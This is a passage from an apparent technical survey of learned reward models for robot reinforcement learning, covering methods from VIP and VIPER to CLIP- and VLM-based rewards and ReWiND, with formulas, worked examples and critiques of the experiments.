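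VIP also tested its reward in a simulated kitchen, where a planner searched for movements that the reward rated highly. With more search, the planner's success rate rose to 44%. The planner did worse with more search when it used several other pretrained embeddings, because it found movements that scored well without advancing the task.

Rank2Reward needs no goal image for a single task. Its network gives each frame a score û, and training raises the probability that the later of two frames ranks higher:

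P(later ranks higher) = e^û(later) / (e^û(later) + e^û(earlier))

The score then becomes a level of progress, p = 1/(1 + e^−û), and the robot receives a reward of log p at each step. This reward rises with the level of progress but is never positive. A level of 0.5 gives −0.69 and a level of 0.95 gives −0.05, so this term penalises the robot for every step it spends short of the goal.

Yang and colleagues had more trouble with places the expert never went. In a maze with walls, the ranking network gave high scores to some unvisited areas, and heading for them didn't always lead to the exit. They therefore added a classifier like GAIL's, with D now the probability that a single frame came from the expert. The full reward is

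r = log p + α log( D / (1 − D) )

where α sets the weight of the classifier. A real arm learned to open a drawer with this reward in 6,079 steps, while GAIL failed to learn the task. The classifier has a price, though. It pulls the policy back towards matching the demonstrator's visited states, and it is sensitive to changes in the background.

TimeRewarder needs neither a goal image nor a classifier. It also learns how far apart in time two frames are, whereas Rank2Reward's training uses only their order.

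### What robots learned from TimeRewarder

Liu and colleagues tested TimeRewarder on ten simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, such as opening a drawer, pulling a lever and dropping a basketball into a basket. For each task, they trained the reward model on 100 expert videos and gave the policy 200,000 steps of practice. The policy succeeded almost every time on nine of the ten tasks.

TimeRewarder also had the highest final success rate and learned fastest on nine of the ten tasks. It was compared with VIP, Rank2Reward, GAIfO and methods that pair the robot's frames with an expert's so that the total difference between them is as small as possible. TimeRewarder even beat Meta-World's hand-written reward on nine tasks. Liu and colleagues say this is because the hand-written formulas give little guidance before the gripper touches the object.

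During practice, the simulator added a success signal to every learned reward in the comparison, so these results don't come from video alone. Each success earned ten times the largest step reward seen in the first 100 attempts. The comparison is still fair, but it shows how well each reward guides a robot towards a success that the simulator detects. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues repeat the tests without this signal. They mention only partly completed tasks and no successes within 200,000 frames, though this may apply only to an added baseline that infers actions from video.

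Liu and colleagues also spread the starting positions more widely than Meta-World normally does. This is more realistic, but it puts the frame-matching methods at a disadvantage because they work best when the robot and the expert start from nearly the same place.

Without the reversed pairs, success fell sharply on the basketball task and on one in which the arm picks up a stick and pushes a kettle with it. Failed grasps are common in both tasks, and the model trained without reversed pairs scored them as partial successes. In one failed attempt at opening a window, an arm made the right movements in mid-air without touching the handle. VIP and Rank2Reward rewarded this attempt, while TimeRewarder's score rose only when an arm moved the window. This result is encouraging, but Liu and colleagues show only one successful and one failed attempt for each of two tasks.

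Videos of people helped when robot videos were scarce. On three tasks, the researchers trained the reward model on one simulated robot demonstration and 20 videos of people doing a real version of the task. Success rates were low with either source alone and much higher with both. Adding 20 human videos to 100 robot demonstrations made little difference to the final result.

TimeRewarder's main stated weakness is back-and-forth motion. Liu and colleagues describe an arm that reaches out to open a drawer, puts something inside and then pulls back through the same position. The same image appears twice, first with four steps left and then with one. A model that uses single frames averages the two and estimates 2.5 steps both times. The frame after the first appearance has three steps left, so the estimate rises from 2.5 to 3 and a necessary movement looks like lost progress. Liu and colleagues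 suggest extending the model to use several earlier frames, which could distinguish the two cases.

### VIPER: paying for predictable video

Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, train a model to predict the next frame of an expert video from the frames before it. In their method, VIPER, the robot earns the log-likelihood of each new frame:

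r = ln p(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ₋ₖ, …, xₜ)

Here x is a frame, and k sets how many earlier frames the model uses. To make prediction manageable, an encoder compresses each image into a grid of codes, 64 of them in the simplest simulations. The frame's log-likelihood is the sum of the log-likelihoods of its codes. If the model gave each correct code a probability of 0.9, the frame's log-likelihood would be 64 × ln 0.9, or about −6.7. If the arm then made a movement that no expert would, and the model had given the ten codes covering it a probability of only 0.05 each, the log-likelihood would be about −35.6, with the other 54 codes still at 0.9.

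By itself, this reward favours the single most likely video, which may look like nothing an expert does. Escontrela and colleagues illustrate the point with a coin that lands on heads 60% of the time. In 1,000 flips, there are typically about 600 heads, but the most likely individual sequence is 1,000 heads in a row. They therefore aim to match the whole range of expert videos, by minimising the KL divergence between the robot's videos and the model's:

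KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[ −ln p(x) ] − H(q)

In this formula, x is now a whole video, q is the distribution of the robot's videos, and p is the distribution the model learned from the expert. H(q), the entropy of q, measures how varied the robot's videos are. A low divergence requires videos that are both likely under the model and varied. VIPER encourages variety with an exploration bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Without the bonus, the policy's behaviour collapsed.

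This objective makes VIPER similar to imitation learning. The divergence reaches zero only when the robot's videos have the same distribution as the model's, so VIPER, like GAIL, discourages the robot from improving on the expert. Escontrela and colleagues compared VIPER with AMP, which, like GAIfO, trains a classifier during practice. VIPER did better in all three groups of tests, and AMP did especially badly when it had to learn from videos of many tasks at once.

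The tests covered 28 tasks: 15 simulated control problems, 7 Atari games and 6 robot-arm tasks. VIPER nearly matched the expert on the control problems and Atari games. On the arm tasks, it did better than RL with the true reward, which the arm received only after a long sequence of correct actions. VIPER also trained one simulated arm on a task that only a different arm performed in the video model's training data.

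However, producing the expert videos required privileged information. The experts for the control problems and games were RL agents trained on the true reward, and the arm videos came from a motion planner with full access to the simulator's state. The tests therefore show that video can replace a hand-written reward once good videos exist, but they don't show that the whole process can do without one.

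### Why a motionless arm can score well

Video is easiest to predict when nothing moves, because each frame is almost identical to the last. It is harder to predict when a robot arm reaches for a drawer, because experts do this at different speeds and along different paths.

Escontrela and colleagues ran into this problem on the robot-arm tasks. When every frame was included, the model gave high likelihoods to motionless attempts, and the resulting policies rarely moved or touched anything. They suspected that neighbouring frames were too similar, since the arm started slowly and the simulator recorded many frames per second. Keeping only every fourth frame made movement easier to distinguish from stillness. A variant that compared predicted and actual embeddings also often left the robot in a fixed pose.

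VIPER can fail this way because its rewards don't cancel out. It rewards each predictable frame separately, so an arm can keep collecting a high reward by staying in a predictable scene, just as it could by staying at 0.8 under a reward for level.

The model also predicts parts of the picture that don't matter to the task. In the expert videos of Pong, the opponent never scores, so its score always shows zero. When the opponent scored during practice, the unfamiliar number made the reward noisy and the policy erratic. Masking the scoreboard made the learned policies more stable.

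### Diffusion Reward and Dream2Reward

A video model can also give a low reward to good behaviour that it hasn't seen before. In *Diffusion Reward*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that VIPER scored expert videos outside its training set much lower than those in it. Their method uses a diffusion model to generate the next frame from random noise, guided by the two most recent frames. The model's predictions should vary less with the starting noise when those two frames look like expert video than when they look unfamiliar. The reward is therefore the negative entropy of these predictions, −H(p(· | recent frames)), instead of the likelihood of the frame that actually followed.

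Huang and colleagues report gains of 38% over the best competing method on seven Meta-World tasks and 35% on three tasks with a simulated robot hand. The robot also received a novelty bonus and a success signal, and the competing methods had the success signal too. Part of the benefit came from randomness in the diffusion process, which helped the robot explore; performance fell when the researchers removed this randomness. The new reward still favours predictability, so a motionless scene with an obvious next frame could score well.

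*Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward differently. Its model takes a written instruction and recent frames, and predicts how the scene's embedding should change over the next half second if the task is going well. The reward depends on how the actual change compares with this prediction. Zhang and colleagues train the model on human and robot videos that they treat as successes, without failure or progress labels.

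The comparison has two parts. The direction term, a, is the cosine of the angle between the actual and predicted changes: 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite ways. The size term, m, is the smaller change divided by the larger, so moving half as far as predicted and moving twice as far both give 0.5. The score is

r = a × m − 0.3 × (1 − m)

| What happens in half a second | a | m | Score |
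|---|---|---|---|
| The predicted change | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half the predicted change, in the right direction | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| A change of the right size in the opposite direction | −1 | 1 | −1 |

An arm that stalls when it should be moving therefore gets a low score, even if its next frame is easy to predict. Before RL, Zhang and colleagues rescale the scores using their average and spread. Rescaling may change the −0.3 but keeps it below the score for making progress.

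In a test on 400 real-robot recordings, the successful attempt had the higher average score in 95% of pairs made up of one success and one failure, compared with 93% for Robometer. When the same trained model was used to score how well it explained the video, the figure fell to about 46%, worse than guessing. This is good evidence that the comparison of changes matters more than the video model itself. However, the 95% probably overstates how well the score detects success, because 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations, while all 166 failures came from a robot policy. A score could do well just by telling the two kinds of recording apart.

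Training policies with the reward tests it more directly. In simulation, robots trained from scratch using only Dream2Reward's score learned to close a drawer and a microwave almost every time. Robots trained with Robo-Dopamine, a model that estimates the progress between two states, learned neither task.

On four real tasks, Zhang and colleagues used reward models to label a fixed set of recordings and guide a cloned policy. The policy succeeded in 34.5% of 200 trials with Dream2Reward, 28% with Robometer and 17% without guidance. Dream2Reward's gain over the unguided policy is clear, but its lead over Robometer is 13 trials, which could be due to chance.

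Removing the written instruction reduced Dream2Reward's share of correctly ordered pairs from 95% to 80%. Successful recordings also scored lower when Zhang and colleagues paired them with the wrong instruction.

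## A reward from a written description: CLIP, GVL and TOPReward

TimeRewarder and VIPER need expert videos of every new task. A model trained on a huge number of captioned pictures may make those videos unnecessary, because it can compare the camera image with a sentence such as "the middle drawer is open". It needs no training on robot data, and a new task requires only a new sentence. Early methods measured how similar the picture was to the sentence. Later ones ask a VLM a question, and the results depend heavily on the question.

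### Similarity between a picture and a sentence

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP, which gives matching pictures and captions similar embeddings. Their method, VLM-RM, computes an embedding g for the goal sentence and an embedding s for each camera image. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is highest when they point the same way:

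R(s) = (g · s) / (‖g‖ ‖s‖)

Lighting, furniture and camera angle also change an image's embedding, so they change the reward too. VLM-RM has an optional correction for this. The designer writes a second sentence, the baseline, which describes the scene without the goal. If the goal is "a humanoid robot kneeling", the baseline is "a humanoid robot". The direction from the baseline's embedding b to the goal's embedding g should then stand for kneeling. The correction moves the image's embedding towards the line through b and g, which shrinks any differences in other directions:

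R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α proj(s) + (1 − α)s − g‖²

All three embeddings are first scaled to length 1. The term proj(s) is the closest point to s on the line. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. With α = 0, the formula gives the plain cosine.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with b = (0.8, −0.6) for "a cabinet" and g = (0.8, 0.6) for "a cabinet with an open drawer". These embeddings differ only in the second number, which therefore represents openness. An image of a half-open drawer in ordinary light has the embedding (1, 0). An image of an open drawer in odd light has the embedding (0, 1), because the light has lowered the first number.

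| α | Half-open, ordinary light | Open, odd light |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| 0.5 | 0.815 | 0.840 |
| 1 | 0.820 | 0.920 |

The plain cosine is higher for the half-open drawer because of the lighting. At full strength, the correction replaces the first number with 0.8 in both images, so only openness affects the comparison and the open drawer scores higher.

The correction can also remove information the task needs. If the direction from "a cabinet" to "a cabinet with its middle drawer open" mostly represents openness, a strong correction could discard the information about which drawer is open. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore treat α as a tunable setting, and they found that most intermediate values worked better than 0 or 1.

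### Poses learned from one sentence

The main test, run without the baseline correction, used a simulated humanoid robot and eight poses, each described in one sentence. One of the researchers watched 100 attempts at each pose and counted a success if the robot held the pose for at least half the time. The robot succeeded every time at kneeling, sitting in a lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It succeeded in 64% of attempts at putting its hands on its hips, and in none at crossing its arms or standing on one leg. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP can't distinguish crossed arms or hands on hips from ordinary standing, and that the robot's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible.

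The results depended heavily on how the simulation looked. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the robot knelt in 36% of attempts. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. CLIP learned mostly from real pictures, so an abstract drawing of a robot may be too unfamiliar for its embeddings to be useful.

Model size mattered even more. The researchers trained the robot to kneel using rewards from four CLIP models, and it succeeded every time with the largest and never with the other three. The reward's agreement with human labels improved smoothly with model size, so it did little to predict the size at which the robot would succeed.

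Two other systems from the same year changed what the embedding represents. *RoboCLIP* (2023) compares a video of the whole attempt with a demonstration video or a written description. *LIV* (2023) further trains a CLIP-style model on videos of people, so that the distance to a goal image or sentence indicates progress. Neither gave reliable rewards from text in later tests. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the text version of RoboCLIP did poorly on three simulated robot-arm tasks. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) tested LIV on robot videos. With written goals, LIV's scores followed the order of the frames no better than random scores would. It did much better with goal images, but in that case visual similarity alone can make the scores rise.

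### Asking which of two pictures is better

A VLM may give inconsistent scores to single pictures but still recognise which of two pictures shows the drawer further open. RL-VLM-F uses such comparisons to train a reward:

1. The robot practises with the current reward, which is random at first, and stores its camera images.
2. The system picks pairs of these images and asks a VLM to describe how well each one meets the written goal, then to choose the better one. It discards pairs for which the VLM finds no difference.
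3. A small network, r, learns to give higher scores to the chosen images.
4. The system rescores the robot's stored experience with the updated network, and the cycle repeats.

Step 3 uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts two scores into the probability that image B beats image A:

P(B beats A) = e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If B's score is higher by 1, this probability is 0.73, and if it is higher by 3, it is 0.95. Training minimises −log P for the choices the VLM made. Rank2Reward uses a formula of the same form, but its labels come from the order of frames in expert videos. The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the probabilities. The reward therefore has no fixed level that means "done".

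Wang and colleagues tested RL-VLM-F on seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, folding a cloth and straightening a rope. It did better than CLIP similarity on all seven. CLIP similarity could solve only the easiest, balancing a pole on a cart. RL-VLM-F also beat a reward network trained on scores between 0 and 1 from the same VLM. On the drawer task, that network always gave a reward of zero, probably because most of the VLM's scores were zero. On every task except cloth folding, RL-VLM-F matched or beat a version that used the simulator's true reward to choose between images.

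The tests made the problem easier in two ways. For the robot-arm tasks, the researchers made the arm invisible in the images so that the VLM's output would depend mainly on the object. The policy also received exact measurements from the simulator, and only the reward used images. A real robot would need some way to erase its arm from the images, and its policy would usually have to rely on the camera.

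The VLM chose wrongly more often when the two images showed similar progress. This made the learned reward noisy, with many small dips during an expert's attempt, but it was good enough to train successful policies.

### Percentages for shuffled frames

Comparing single images ignores what happened earlier in the attempt. Ma, Hejna and colleagues introduced Generative Value Learning (GVL), which gives a VLM 30 frames from one video and prompts it to estimate what percentage of the task is complete in each. GVL needs no training, and the VLM can use its earlier answers when scoring the next frame.

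The frames are in random order. When Ma and colleagues kept them in their original order, the VLM gave steadily rising percentages whether the attempt had succeeded or failed. They suspect that the VLM had learned to rely on frame order from training on ordered video. Shuffling removes this cue, so the VLM has to base its percentages on the content of the frames. The prompt still identifies the opening frame, because the shuffled frames alone would not show whether a drawer was opening or closing.

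The researchers tested GVL by measuring how well its percentages recovered the true order of frames in expert videos, using a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. On one large set of robot recordings, GVL with Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.74, while asking about each frame separately gave −0.08. On 250 harder tasks for a two-armed robot, such as folding a dress, the median score was 0.12. It rose to 0.37 when the prompt included one solved example of the same task, and videos of people doing the task also helped.

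GVL can also detect failures, because frames from a stalled or repeated movement look alike and are hard to put in order. In a simulated test, treating a correlation above 0.5 as success was right 71% of the time, compared with 62% for asking the VLM directly whether the robot had succeeded. But frames from a clumsy success can also be hard to order, and frames from a smooth movement that opens the wrong drawer might be easy to order.

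On a real robot, the researchers used GVL to give more weight to the steps of a demonstration that seemed to make more progress. Across seven tasks with ten trials each, total successes rose from 37.5 to about 40 (some trials earned partial credit), a gain that could be due to chance. Closing a laptop improved from 6.5 to 9, while opening a drawer fell from 6 to 4. The overhead camera did not show the drawer's progress clearly, and the correlation for that task was only 0.09.

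### Reading a probability instead of a number

GVL works much less well with openly available VLMs. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that these models could follow the video but were bad at writing accurate numbers. Their method shows the VLM the video so far, states that the robot in it completes the task, and asks whether this statement is true. Before a language model writes a word, it calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). TOPReward reads the probability of "True" and never uses any written answer:

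rₜ = log p("True" | frames 1 to t, instruction)

A probability of 1% gives a reward of −4.6, and a probability of 50% gives −0.7. The score at time t needs only the frames up to t, so a robot could receive it during an attempt. GVL, as tested, needs frames from the whole video.

Chen and colleagues chose "True" because its probability differed most between successful and failed attempts. They also tried the probability of the instruction's own words, but this worked less well. They suspect that an apple in view makes the word "apple" likely, even if the robot hasn't peeled it.

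With the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, TOPReward's correlation with frame order was 0.87 on 33 public robot datasets, compared with 0.22 for GVL. On 113 tasks that the researchers recorded themselves, the figures were 0.94 and 0.32. TOPReward also slightly outscored the trained reward model Robometer on both sets. However, adding the usual chat formatting to the prompt can reduce TOPReward's accuracy a lot, and Google's interface to Gemini requires that formatting. This may explain why GVL did better than TOPReward with Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 0.57 to 0.43.

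Any score that rises with time would do well on frame order, so Chen and colleagues also checked whether TOPReward responded to the instruction. For 150 successful recordings, they compared the final score under the correct instruction with the score under instructions from other tasks. The average fell from −1.68 to −5.04, equivalent to a drop in probability from about 19% to 0.6%. This is strong evidence that the score depends on the instruction. However, an instruction from another task may be easier to reject than a closely related one, such as "open the upper drawer" when the arm has opened the middle one.

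TOPReward could also separate success from failure. In a test with 150 successes and 129 failures, a version that combined several prompts scored the success higher than the failure in about 94% of pairs with Qwen3-VL-8B and 97% with a larger model. Robometer's figure was 93%.

The real-robot test used weighted demonstrations, as GVL's did. Steps with a larger rise in rₜ counted for more, up to twice the normal weight. Across six tasks with ten trials each, the total score, including partial credit, rose from 28.7 to 40.7 out of 60. This gain is much larger than GVL's, but weighting demonstrations is a less demanding test of a reward score than RL.

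### Asking directly whether the robot succeeded

The simplest approach is to show a VLM the whole attempt and ask whether it succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models this way on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. Three quarters of the failures had happened naturally. The paper reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model identifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, while Gemma 4 31B scored 0.75 and the older GPT-4o scored 0.69.

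The models did well when an object visibly moved to a new place, but badly when success depended on contact, such as whether a part was fully inserted. None exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks of this kind. When the evidence was unclear, they tended to answer that the robot had succeeded, which would reinforce failed attempts in RL. More reasoning didn't correct this bias. Cropping the video to the region that decided the outcome raised the best model's score by about two percentage points.

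General models did better in this test than VLMs fine-tuned to detect robot failures, including RoboReward's larger model, which scored 0.62. But the ranking depends on the task and the prompt. In Liang and colleagues' tests for Robometer, GPT-5-mini with GVL's method did much worse than RoboReward.

### The sentence as part of the specification

With any of these methods, the designers specify the task in a sentence. "Open the middle drawer" doesn't specify the required distance of 54 mm, or whether the arm may knock over a cup on the way. A hand-written formula has to state the distance, whereas a VLM fills such gaps with whatever it learned in training, which the designers can't look up. Rocamonde and colleagues warn that the reward will be wrong if the text leaves out something people want or the VLM generalises badly, and they recommend monitoring the trained robot independently. In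 their survey of progress rewards, Zhang and colleagues add that language tends to leave out more physical detail as tasks become longer and involve more interaction.

A sentence can still describe a goal better than a formula. In one RL-VLM-F task, an arm had to sweep a cube into a hole. The simulator's hand-written reward also increased when the arm grasped the cube, which the task did not require. The written description covered only the distance between the cube and the hole, and a policy trained from that description did better than one trained on preferences from the hand-written reward.

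Wording also affects the score when the meaning stays the same. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) pairs 2,390 real-robot recordings of known progress with 21,673 checked paraphrases of their instructions, about nine per recording. The paraphrases changed individual words, changed the grammar, or switched between describing an action and describing its result, as in "open the middle drawer" and "the middle drawer should be open". Rewording the instruction could change a VLM's rating of the same recording from failure to success. The problem affected both open and proprietary VLMs, grew as the wording moved further from the original, and did not reliably shrink with larger models or explicit reasoning. Reward models trained on labelled robot recordings were much more stable.

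The instruction usually stays the same while a robot practises a task, so paraphrasing wouldn't change the reward from one attempt to the next. But designers have to choose the wording before training, and two wordings that seem equivalent to them may produce different policies. A success threshold that works with one wording may also fail with another.

### Rewriting the instruction from demonstrations

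Designers can test the wording on a few recordings before the robot starts to practise. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) first trained a simulated arm without this check. The arm had to assemble a nut, and a VLM's yes-or-no answers were its only reward. The VLM often gave the reward before the task was complete. During training, the reward rose steadily but the arm never completed the task, a clear case of reward hacking.

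Their method, Demo2Reward, searches for a better instruction using 3 to 10 demonstrations in which a person has marked when the task is complete. It cuts each demonstration off at every time step, which produces many clips of unfinished attempts and some of finished ones. A second VLM sees examples of the first one's mistakes and proposes a new instruction. Demo2Reward keeps the new version if it increases

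(share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips accepted)

The small weight makes avoiding false positives far more important than recognising every success. On a task where an arm had to move a can, the original instruction accepted every finished clip but also 26.1% of the unfinished ones, for a score of 0.739 + 0.01 = 0.749. The best rewrite accepted no unfinished clips and 68.8% of the finished ones, for a score of about 1.007. An instruction that made the VLM always answer "no" would score almost as much, 1, and a search that reaches such an instruction rarely goes on to find a better one. The researchers therefore run several searches from different starting points and keep the best result.

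The new instructions describe what success looks like in more detail, such as a mug being fully under a coffee machine. Some are also false, including one that calls a blue stick red, apparently because that matches how the VLM represents the scene. The instruction that gives the best reward may therefore not describe the task accurately to a human reader.

On four simulated arm tasks, Demo2Reward increased success rates by up to 40%. Among the other VLM rewards, only GVL and the plain yes-or-no question led to any success, and both did far worse than the true reward. GVL ran on an open Qwen3-VL model here, so it might have done better with Gemini. On a real robot putting a lid on a pot, Demo2Reward worked as well, on average over three training runs, as a hand-defined success test. The policies in all these tests also learned from demonstrations, so the robots didn't have to discover the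 tasks from the reward alone.

Gumbsch and colleagues note that the rewritten instruction may fit the few demonstrations too closely and stop working if the camera or lighting changes. Every unfinished clip is the beginning of a successful demonstration, so none shows an arm pulling out the upper drawer instead of the middle one. An instruction could therefore give all of these clips low rewards and still reward the robot for acting on the wrong object.

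## Teaching a reward model about failure by rewinding successes: ReWiND

A robot in training fails far more often than it succeeds, but most of the video available for training a reward model shows successes. ReWiND, which Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, simulates the missing failures by playing part of each successful video backwards. It is meant to teach a robot a new task from a written instruction, without a demonstration of that task.

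### Video-Language Critic

Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Video-Language Critic*, had already tried to separate what a robot should accomplish from how it should move. Their reward model gives a score S to the first t frames of a video v with caption c. Training pushes the score of a video with its own caption above its score with other captions. It also adds a penalty whenever the score drops during a successful video:

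penalty = Σₜ max(0, S(v₁…vₜ, c) − S(v₁…vₜ₊₁, c))

If the score runs 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, for example, the penalty is 0.1.

The researchers trained one version of the critic on 698,000 recordings of real robots and used it to reward a simulated arm on 25 Meta-World tasks. The arm's average success rate was 63%, compared with 58% for a success signal alone, but the difference was within the margin of error. On the tasks the arm could learn with either reward, it learned about twice as fast with the critic. A version trained on 40 Meta-World tasks did better on six tasks it had never seen, with 72% against 41%. In all these tests, the policy still received the success signal, as well as exact measurements from the simulator.

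The penalty teaches the model to raise its scores during a success, but not when to lower them. Alakuijala and colleagues therefore added about 1,600 failed attempts, which they made by replacing most of the demonstrator's actions with random ones. They consider failures easy to collect. Zhang and colleagues disagree, because people recording demonstrations would have to record failures too, and failures would have to be added to existing datasets.

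### Progress targets and mismatched instructions

ReWiND trains its reward model on a few demonstrations per task, recorded in the robot's own workspace. These cover few objects and phrasings, so ReWiND adds about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot data from many laboratories. A language model also writes five to ten extra instructions for each workspace task. Existing networks, kept fixed, convert the images and the instruction into embeddings, so only a small network on top of them needs training.

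For each frame of a successful video, the target is the fraction of the video that has passed. The model also sees videos with the wrong instruction, for which every target is zero. With R for the model's output, z for the instruction, o for the frames of the matching video and o′ for those of an unrelated one, the loss is

L_progress = Σₜ (R(o₁…oₜ, z) − t/T)² + Σₜ R(o′₁…o′ₜ, z)²

where both sums run from t = 1 to T. In a ten-frame video of an arm opening the middle drawer, frame 4 has a target of 0.4. If the system combines "open the middle drawer" with a video of an arm folding a towel, the target is 0 throughout.

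The system picks the unrelated video at random, so most mismatches are easy to spot. A few are closer to a failure where the robot acts on the wrong object, since the real-robot data include similar tasks such as opening a green bin and opening a blue one.

### Rewinding a clip

To make a failure, the system picks a random frame i, plays the video forward to that frame, then plays k frames backwards and discards the rest. A video of a gripper closing on a cup then looks like one in which the gripper takes hold of the cup and loses it. The targets rise to i/T and fall again:

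L_rewind = Σₜ₌₁ⁱ (R(o₁…oₜ, z) − t/T)² + Σₜ₌₁ᵏ (R(o₁…oᵢ, oᵢ₋₁…oᵢ₋ₜ, z) − (i − t)/T)²

Suppose the original video has ten frames, and the clip runs forward to frame 6 and then back to frame 3, so T = 10, i = 6 and k = 3. The table shows the targets and the errors of a model that only counts frames.

| Position in the clip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
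| Original frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Target | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Output of a frame counter | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The frame counter has a loss of 0.56. A model whose prediction rises to 0.6 and stays there has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.14. Only a model that lowers its prediction to match the rewound frames has a loss of zero. All three would have a loss of zero on the original video, played forward with its own instruction.

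ReWiND rewinds 80% of its training videos. In a tenth of those, it reverses only the last three frames, to imitate attempts that nearly succeed.

The network still needs information about the direction of time to tell pulling from pushing. The usual solution is to attach a position code to every frame. But ReWiND reduces each video to 16 frames, so in an ordinary success the code for position 8 would mean "half done", and the network could estimate progress from the code alone. To remove this easiest way of counting frames, ReWiND attaches a code only to the first frame, much as GVL's prompt identifies only the opening frame.

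### Where the actions come in

The reward model learns without action data, but the policy needs it. Before the new task, offline RL trains the policy on the local demonstrations, which include motor commands, using the reward model's score for each step as the reward.

During practice, ReWiND rewards the level of progress at each step and ends the attempt on success, so a robot could collect more reward by stalling just short of the goal. A bonus for success counteracts this. On the real robot, the bonus is 125 and an attempt lasts at most 250 steps. Suppose progress rises by 0.01 per step. Without discounting, an arm that finishes at step 100 collects 50.5 in progress rewards, while one that stops at 0.8 and waits for the attempt to end collects 168.4. The bonus raises the total for finishing to 175.5, only slightly more than for waiting.

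Zhang and colleagues considered triggering the bonus when the model's score passed a threshold, instead of having a human supervisor trigger it, but the range of scores differs too much between unseen tasks.

### What the robots learned

In simulation, Zhang and colleagues trained the reward model and the policy on 20 Meta-World tasks, then let the arm practise eight others for 100,000 steps each. ReWiND reached a success rate of 79%, averaged over the middle half of the results. Video-Language Critic reached about 40%, and training with the success bonus alone hardly worked. Video-Language Critic was trained here on only five demonstrations per task and no failed attempts, so the comparison mainly shows that ReWiND needs less data. The researchers chose the eight tasks because the policy already behaved reasonably on them.

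The real robot was a pair of low-cost arms. With ReWiND's reward, about an hour of practice per task raised the average success rate on five tasks from 12% to 68%. With Video-Language Critic as the reward, it rose from 8% to 10%. However, the tasks were less new than "unseen" suggests. Two of them, separating two cups and folding a towel, were ordinary training tasks. The other three varied a familiar task by adding clutter around a bin, placing a plate further away, or calling for a "fruit-colored object" in the instruction.

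A good reward was not always enough to improve a policy. ReWiND did not help when the policy began by confidently doing the wrong task. On the real arms, RL also had to keep the policy close to its pretrained behaviour. With a weaker constraint, the policy sometimes learned poor solutions, such as pushing a cup along with the arm instead of picking it up.

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the reward model one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They measured how well the model's scores tracked elapsed time in successful videos of unseen tasks, and how well those scores ranked failures, near-successes and successes. Both measures are correlations with a maximum of 1.

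| Version of the reward model | Follows time in successes | Ranks attempts by outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Full ReWiND | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| No rewinding | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| No extra instructions | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| No Open X-Embodiment video | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| No local demonstrations | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| Position code on every frame | 0.85 | 0.71 |

Rewinding clearly helps the model recognise failure, although the local demonstrations matter far more. Adding a position code to every frame made the model's scores follow time more closely but rank attempts less accurately. The researchers did not train policies with these reduced versions, so they did not measure how rewinding affects what a robot learns.

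### A dropped cup is not a success played backwards

In their survey of reward models, Liang and colleagues object that rewinding teaches a model to give lower scores to backward playback, whereas a real drop happens forward in time. When a video of an arm lifting a cup runs backwards, the gripper lowers the cup, sets it upright on the table, opens and withdraws. In a real drop, the gripper may carry on towards the shelf while the cup lies on its side below, a scene that no rewound video contains.

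Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some rewound clips are physically implausible, but argue that this should do no harm because the robot will never produce such clips, so their scores will never affect its training. That may be right, but it doesn't address real failures that are missing from the training data. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue that altered successes cannot faithfully represent the failures of a robot acting on its own. They found that ReWiND agreed less with human judges as tasks became more complex.

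The objection is weaker for reversible movements, such as a drawer sliding shut. Rewinding should work worst when gravity or contact makes the process irreversible, as with spilled liquid.

### Real retries

People who demonstrate tasks by remote control often fumble and try again, so ordinary demonstrations already contain some real mistakes. Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, use them in a method called ReTVL. An annotator marks only the moment at which each correction begins. Training then pushes the score at that moment below the scores shortly before and after it, using the loss

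L = −w log σ((V₊ − V₋)/c)

V₊ and V₋ are the scores of the frames that should rank higher and lower, c is a constant, and σ gives the same probability as the Bradley–Terry formula. The weight w is smaller for frames further from the marked moment, where the order is less certain. Elsewhere in a successful video, the target is t/T, as in ReWiND.

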